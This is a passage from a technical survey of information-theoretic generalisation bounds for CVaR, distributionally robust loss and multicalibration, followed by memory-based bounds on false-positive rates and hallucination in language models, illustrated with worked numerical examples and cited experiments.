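where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Take ten examples with losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, four times 0.1 and three times 0. The mean loss is 0.2. At α = 0.8, CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, 0.7, and any threshold τ between 0.2 and 0.5 gives this minimum.

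Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of at least a given size. If CVaR at α = 0.9 is 0.3, no group that makes up 10% or more of the population has a mean loss above 0.3. The analyst doesn't have to list the groups in advance.

### Distributionally robust loss

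CVaR gives each example a weight of at most 1/(1 − α). Distributionally robust loss limits a power of the weights instead. For the Cressie-Read family of divergences, it is

max over q of (1/n) Σ qᵢℓᵢ,

where the weights qᵢ are non-negative and average 1, and the average of qᵢᶜ is at most 1 + c(c − 1)ε. A larger radius ε allows more reweighting, and c > 1 determines how strongly the limit penalises extreme weights.

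At c = 2, the robust loss is the mean plus √(2ε) standard deviations, as long as no loss needs a negative weight. For the ten losses above and ε = 0.1, it is 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.32. The largest loss gets a weight of 2.15, and each loss of zero gets 0.67.

Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to minimise this loss on handwritten digits mixed with a few typewritten digits. When 1% of the training images were typewritten, the ordinarily trained classifier misclassified 10.7% of new typewritten nines and the robustly trained classifier 5.8%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

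### How much one example can matter

Computing each of the three statistics means solving an optimisation problem that depends on the batch, so the training and ghost batches may lead to different subgroups, thresholds or weights. If we replace the loss of 0.9 in the example with 0, the two largest losses become 0.5 and 0.2, and CVaR falls to 0.35. The example with a loss of 0.2 goes from no weight to a weight of 5, although its own loss hasn't changed. So swapping one pair can change more than that pair's own contribution. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes the same difficulty for CVaR, where an analysis has to control the instability of the threshold as well as the variation in the tail.

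As before, L is at most β√n, where β is the most that replacing one example can change the statistic. For a fixed subgroup and score test, each example contributes between −1/n and 1/n to MC. Replacing one therefore changes any of these averages, and hence their maximum, by at most 2/n. For CVaR with losses between 0 and 1, β is 1/((1 − α)n). At n = 10,000 and α = 0.9, the statistic averages 1,000 losses, so one of them can change it by 0.001. For the robust loss, Futami and Fujisawa obtain

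β = κ·n^(1/c − 1), with κ = (1 + c(c − 1)ε)^(1/c).

This last constant gives a useless bound at c = 2, where L equals κ and does not shrink as n grows. With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the constraint limits any single weight to 110. The bounded-differences inequality sums the squared effects as if all 10,000 examples could have this weight at once. The average squared weight would then be 12,000, but the constraint allows only 1.2.

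Futami and Fujisawa fix this by using Euclidean distance to measure how far the losses move. The robust loss is a convex function of the n losses, and moving them a distance d changes it by at most d‖w‖/n, where w is the weight vector. The constraint limits ‖w‖ to κ√n at c = 2. By a concentration inequality for convex functions, the statistic on each batch is then sub-Gaussian with parameter κ/√n, and taking the difference between two batches doubles the parameter. So L is at most 2κ/√n, which is 0.022 instead of 1.1.

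For CVaR, the same argument gives L = 2/√((1 − α)n), which is smaller than the constant from β when α is above 0.75. The table shows the resulting bounds for n = 10,000 and an f-CMI of 5 nats, with ε = 0.1 for the robust losses.

| Statistic | Largest effect of one example (β) | Bound from β | Bound from Euclidean geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Multicalibration | 0.0002 | 0.063 | 0.13 |
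| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Robust loss, c = 2 | 0.011 | 3.5 | 0.069 |
| Robust loss, c = 1.5 | 0.049 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Robust loss, c = 1.25 | 0.16 | 51 | 1.03 |

The same 5 nats thus allow a gap of 0.03 in average loss and 0.2 in CVaR. For a fixed amount of information, the Euclidean bound on the robust loss shrinks like 1/√n when c is at least 2 and like n^(−(c − 1)/c) when c is between 1 and 2. At c = 1.25, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data.

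These bounds don't improve when the training value is small. For CVaR, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a tighter bound in that case, because its main term is of order √(CVaR·K/((1 − α)n)), where CVaR is the training value and K measures the complexity of the learner's output. With a training CVaR of 0.01, K = 5 and (1 − α)n = 1000, this term is about 0.007, ignoring constants and logarithms.

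### From the ghost batch to the population

CMI does not bound the difference between a statistic's value on the ghost sample and its value on the population. That difference depends on how many subgroups, thresholds or weightings are available when computing the statistic.

For multicalibration with 1,000 subgroups and 20 score ranges, the statistic is the largest of 40,000 averages, counting both signs. On n = 10,000 fresh examples, its expected error is at most √(2 log 40,000/n) = 0.046. With a million subgroups, the bound is 0.059.

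For CVaR, Futami and Fujisawa cover all thresholds at once by comparing the distribution of losses in the batch with the true distribution. This gives an expected error of at most √(π/(2n))/(1 − α), which is 0.125 for n = 10,000 and α = 0.9. With the information term included, the bound on the expected absolute gap between the population and training CVaR is 0.34. The 0.125 bound is loose, since the standard deviation of a fixed model's measured CVaR is at most about 0.03 in large samples.

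The robust loss can be much harder to measure because it may depend on very rare events. Suppose the loss is 1 for one person in 10,000 and 0 for everyone else. The mean loss is 0.0001, but the robust loss at c = 1.25 and ε = 0.1 is 0.014. A batch of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no such person, in which case the measured robust loss is 0. Duchi and Namkoong use such distributions to prove that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than n^(−(c − 1)/c) for c between 1 and 2. Their upper bound on the error shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but its constants are large. At c = 2, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it allows an error of about 7 at 95% confidence, although the losses lie between 0 and 1.

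Multicalibration avoids the extra cost if we need only an upper limit on the population value. As with the highest group error, the population MC is at most the expected ghost MC. This gives

expected population MC ≤ expected training MC + 2√(2·f-CMI/n)

for any number of subgroups. If the training MC averages 0.01 and the f-CMI is 5 nats, the population MC averages at most 0.073. A rich collection can still raise the training value, however. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.3 for everyone, and we check 1,000 random subgroups that each contain half of the 10,000 people, the measured MC averages about 0.009.

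The inequality is reversed for CVaR because CVaR is a minimum over thresholds, so its measured value on fresh data is too low on average. If exactly 10% of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, the true CVaR at α = 0.9 is 1. In a batch of 10,000, the number of people with a loss of 1 is often below 1,000, and the measured CVaR averages 0.988. The measured robust loss is also too low on average, so the same shortcut works for neither statistic.

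The swap also requires batches of equal size, but held-out sets are usually smaller than training sets. Futami and Fujisawa extend the bound to smaller held-out batches by adding a term that again depends on the number of subgroups. With 2,000 held-out examples, 10,000 training examples and the 40,000 averages above, this term is 0.19.

A small gap doesn't make a model multicalibrated either, since its multicalibration error could be large on both the training data and new data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a predictor with a multicalibration error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, while halving the bound on the gap takes four times as much if the conditional mutual information stays the same.

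### Noisy logistic regression on flight data

Futami and Fujisawa first tested the bounds on Flights200K, a data set of US flights, with training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples. They fitted a logistic regression with eight parameters and measured multicalibration over nine subgroups and five score ranges. Without noise, the fitted parameters would almost always reveal every coin, and the bound would be 2.35. They therefore added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.05 or 0.1 to each parameter.

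The noise also makes the information easy to calculate. For each sampled pair, they fitted the model once with each of the two examples, keeping the rest of the training set unchanged. The noisy parameters then follow one of two Gaussian distributions with the same variance, and the information about the coin depends only on r, the distance between their centres divided by σ. When r is small, the information is about r²/8 nats, so the pair's contribution to the bound, 2√(2·r²/8), is about r. The bound is therefore below 1 when swapping one example typically moves the fitted parameters by less than about one standard deviation of the noise.

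The estimated bound fell roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the training set grew, dropping below 1 for the larger training sets. It was above the measured gap in every setting. Some looseness was inevitable because this calculation uses the information in the parameters, which is at least as large as the information the theorem requires.

They used the same models to test the other two statistics, with squared error as the loss. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.95 increased the CVaR bound, but the measured gap did not rise consistently. For the robust loss with c between 1.25 and 4, the measured gaps were nearly the same, but the bounds differed widely. At c = 1.25 and σ = 0.05, the bound was still above 1 with 32,768 examples. Doubling the noise lowered the bounds but often increased the measured gaps in CVaR and robust loss, because the noise that hides the coins also changes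 the predictions.

### A vision transformer on CelebA

The second experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. Futami and Fujisawa trained a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to predict whether a person has blond hair. They measured multicalibration over 18 overlapping subgroups, such as people with glasses or wavy hair. They also measured CVaR at α = 0.2, the mean of the worst 80% of losses. The training sets had between 4,052 and 81,040 images.

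There is no formula for the distribution of a trained transformer's parameters, so the information was estimated by retraining. Ten pairs were sampled from each of three supersamples, and the network was trained seven times with each example of a pair, while the choice of training example in every other pair stayed fixed. This took 420 training runs for each sample size. Each run gave a measurement of how much swapping the pair's two examples changed the statistic, and a nearest-neighbour estimator was used to estimate the information between these changes and the choice of training example. The result was far above the observed gap at every sample size, for both statistics.

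Futami and Fujisawa call this result a proxy rather than a bound because each information estimate uses only 14 observations and may be too high or too low. They also warn that averaging the square roots of these estimates may not give an upper bound. The averaging would be valid if the information were known exactly, because the proof works separately for each fixed setting of the other coins, so the main weakness is the estimation.

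The estimation method may also explain why the proxy is so large. When the coin has no effect, the nearest-neighbour estimates scatter around zero. The software sets negative estimates to zero, and the square root then enlarges the small positive ones. With 14 observations per pair, this alone would produce a proxy of roughly 0.5 for multicalibration and 0.35 for CVaR. A larger training set would not lower these values, because each pair would still have 14 observations. More training runs per pair would lower them, but each run requires retraining the whole network.

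## Recognising true statements from a model's scores

For the statistics discussed so far, the bound on a model's error is smaller when the model reveals less about the selection bits. The opposite holds when the selection decides which statements are true. If the truth follows no pattern, as with birthdays or phone numbers, a model can separate facts from false claims only by retaining information about which claims are facts.

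Xu and colleagues study this problem with selector-density CMI, a version of CMI that selects n items uniformly at random from a list of N and is named after the density ρ = n/N. In their random-fact setting, the items are plausible claims. The n selected claims are true, the rest are false, and the model trains on every true claim. It then gives each claim a factuality score between 0 and 1, and we accept the claims whose scores reach a threshold. The recall a is the share of true claims we accept, and the false-positive rate b is the share of false claims we accept. Each accepted false claim counts as a hallucination, a plausible but false statement from a language model.

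### One inequality with two uses

Let I be the information that a random item's loss or score carries about whether the selection includes that item. By the Jensen-Shannon identity, I is small when selected and unselected items have similar losses or scores. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues prove

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( I / (2ρ(1 − ρ)) ),

and the same right-hand side limits |a − b| when the items are claims. If the selection includes half of the items and I is 0.02 nats, both differences are at most 0.2. A model that accepts 60% of the facts then also accepts at least 40% of the false claims.

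A model that generalises well treats ghost examples like training examples. In the random-fact setting this is a mistake, because the ghost examples are the unselected claims, which are false.

### The bound for rare facts

Suppose that all N scores together carry at most R nats per true claim about the selection. As n grows and facts become rare (ρ tends to 0), Xu and colleagues prove that

b ≥ exp( −(R + h(a)) / a ),

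where h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) is the entropy of a coin with heads probability a. With R = 2, the false-positive rate is at least e⁻² ≈ 0.135 at perfect recall and about 0.076 at a recall of 0.9.

Suppose a model with perfect recall accepts L of the N claims, including all n facts. This leaves at most a fraction (L/N)ⁿ of the possible sets of facts, and narrowing them this far takes at least n log(N/L) nats. A model with R nats per fact must therefore accept at least a share e^(−R) of all claims on average, and nearly all of these are false when facts are rare. Picking out a person's birthday from 365 dates takes 5.9 nats. With 2 nats per person, a model that accepts every correct date also accepts about 48 wrong ones per person.

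For lower recall, the proof adds up the information that each score carries about its own claim. The sum is at most nR plus a correction of order log n, which arises because the number of true claims is fixed. Replacing each score with a decision to accept or reject cannot increase the information. When facts are rare, almost all decisions concern false claims, so the information per fact approaches the KL divergence between coins with heads probabilities a and b:

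a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ R.

Dropping the term −(1 − a) log(1 − b), which is never negative, and solving for b gives the theorem.

This limit applies to every threshold because thresholding adds no information to the scores. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall. With R = 2, recall is at most 58% when the false-positive rate is 1%.

### The best use of limited memory

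Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat the same problem as membership testing, in which a program stores a set in limited memory and must then tell whether an item belongs to it. They prove that the minimum memory per fact is the KL divergence between the score distributions of facts and false claims, and that some testers reach this minimum, so the bound at perfect recall can't be improved. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 4.6 nats of memory per fact at perfect recall, and still requires 3.8 if the model may forget a tenth of the facts.

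They also work out which scores make the best use of memory under log loss, which is −log x for a score of x on a fact and −log(1 − x) for a score of x on a false claim. In the limit of rare facts, the only optimal choice is to give every fact the same high score, give a fraction e^(−R) of the false claims exactly that score, and give the rest 0. No threshold can then reject the high-scoring false claims without also rejecting all the facts.

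Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and some false strings scored as high as the real ones. The divergence between the two score distributions was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models reached. It was 14–22% above the minimum when they fine-tuned the pretrained language model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs. The small transformers stored about 1.4 nats per parameter, but fine-tuning stored only 0.12 to 0.19 nats per trainable parameter, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to R.

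### Rules, arbitrary facts and excess memorisation

Much of what people know follows from rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. Xu and colleagues call the two given facts atomic and the derived one composite. In their extended setting, a random set of atomic facts and an independent set of rules generate all the facts, and the learner trains on a random selection of them. A fact may now be true without being in the training set Z. The information in the model W splits exactly into

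I(W; Z) = I(W; rules) + I(W; atomic facts | rules) + I(W; selection | all facts).

This follows from the chain rule, because the rules, the atomic facts and the selection together determine the training set. Learning the rules lets the model infer composite facts it has not seen. Memorising atomic facts gives it knowledge that it cannot infer from the rules. The last term, selector-density CMI or excess memorisation, measures the information the model contains about which facts the learner saw, which adds nothing to its knowledge of the world.

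If the total is at most C nats, all three compete for it. With n₁ rare atomic facts and perfect recall of them, Xu and colleagues obtain

C_rule + C_gap + n₁ log(1/b) ≤ C.

Here C_rule is the least information needed to recover the rules, and C_gap is the least excess memorisation that could produce the observed generalisation gap. The bound also covers training sets that contain every atomic fact and a random selection of composite ones.

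Suppose there are 10,000 atomic facts and a budget of 30,000 nats. If the whole budget goes to atomic facts, the false-positive rate is at least 5.0%. If the rules take 8,000 nats, it is at least 11.1%. A gap of 0.1, with 10,000 of 20,000 composite facts in the training set, accounts for only 50 nats and barely changes the result. But excess memorisation can use far more nats than the gap indicates. Storing exactly which composite facts are in the training set would take 13,858 nats, and with the rules still taking 8,000, the false-positive rate would be at least 44%.

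The mix of training data also matters. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can learn only the centre of a bell curve, with the standard deviation fixed at 1. Suppose atomic facts are numbers near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each composite fact adds an independent number near 1 with the same spread. If the model must accept 90% of both kinds, it does best when composite facts make up 53% of its training data, and it still accepts 49% of the false values it generates. More memory would not help, because a single centre can't represent two separate groups.

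### Experiments with relational facts

Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in transformers they trained from scratch on facts made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity. They trained every model on all the atomic facts and some of the composite ones. The factuality score was the probability the model assigned to the second entity. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, which makes recall perfect. They then replaced the second entity of each atomic fact with every other entity and counted how many of these false claims passed the threshold.

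They varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95%, using 4,096 rules and 24,704 atomic facts. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep false positives low, while larger models were less sensitive to this share. They also compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules while keeping the numbers of atomic and composite training facts fixed. More rules led to more false positives at the same model size, and larger models again did better. In a smaller experiment with 1,024 rules, the larger models had few false positives and near-perfect accuracy on unseen composite facts.

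This pattern fits the theory, but the experiments did not measure the three kinds of information. The threshold also depends on the lowest-scoring fact. If a model gives every atomic fact a high score but one composite fact a low score, the threshold falls and the number of atomic false positives can rise.

The small models may not have run out of memory. With 32,768 entities, storing the second entity of every atomic fact takes at most 257,000 nats, and the 4,096 rules add at most about 37,000. The smallest network listed has 660,000 parameters, enough for about 900,000 nats at the rate that Guo and Li measured for networks trained from scratch. Its architecture or training may have limited it more than its size did.

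### Patterns, unseen facts and rarity

The random-fact bound assumes that truth follows no pattern. If there is a pattern, storing its rules takes memory but can save much more. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how much a pattern can help. Suppose a model has 111 nats (160 bits) of memory for the answers to 2,500 questions, each with ten options. If the answers are independent, their bound implies that the model gets at least 80% wrong, compared with 90% for guessing, even if it saw every answer in training. If 250 base facts determine all the answers through known rules, this minimum falls to 53%.

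The bound also assumes a closed world, in which the training data contain every true claim. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption and separate errors on facts absent from the training data from errors on facts the model stored imprecisely. With 5,000 such questions and the same memory, increasing the number of training facts from 50 to 500 raises the minimum error on those facts from 1% to 65%. But the minimum error over all questions falls slightly, from 89.1% to 87.5%, because the training data contain more of the answers.

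Qwen3 and DeepSeek models fine-tuned on invented facts made the same two kinds of error. The error rate on the training facts rose with the number of facts, and in the Qwen3-8B tests this rise began at a larger number of facts when more parameters were trainable. The error rate on entities missing from the training data stayed near the 90% expected from guessing.

The rarity of true claims matters less. At perfect recall and 2 nats per fact, the trade-off that Guo and Li derive for any fraction of true claims gives a minimum false-positive rate of 9.1% if 10% of claims are true, and 13.1% if 1% are. This minimum approaches 13.5% as true claims become very rare.

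### Errors without a memory limit

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain hallucination without assuming that the model's memory is limited. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so we can use it as a classifier that labels a text valid when its probability is high enough. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate if false texts far outnumber valid ones and the model is calibrated.

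"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, on arbitrary facts, a calibrated model hallucinates at least about as often as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many others are missing from the training data, and a model can't learn those however much memory it has.

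Calibration forces errors here because it concerns the probability of generating a text. Xu and colleagues instead consider scores calibrated as probabilities of truth, which limit errors. If we accept only claims with a score of at least 0.9, at least 90% of the accepted claims are true, although we may accept very few.

The two accounts seem to disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI says in an article for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that it is not, because models can abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know".

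The memory bound allows a model to store some facts exactly and abstain on the rest, but abstaining lowers recall. With 2 nats per person, a model could store 34% of birthdays exactly. For 10,000 random 13-digit ID numbers, it could store only about 9% exactly with 2 nats per number. This share tends to zero as the number of false claims per fact grows, which is why the theorem for rare facts rules out a false-positive rate of zero at any fixed recall.

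Kalai and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on 4,326 factual questions. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and correct answers from 71% to 61%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the more cautious version lower. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the cautious version averages 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the original.
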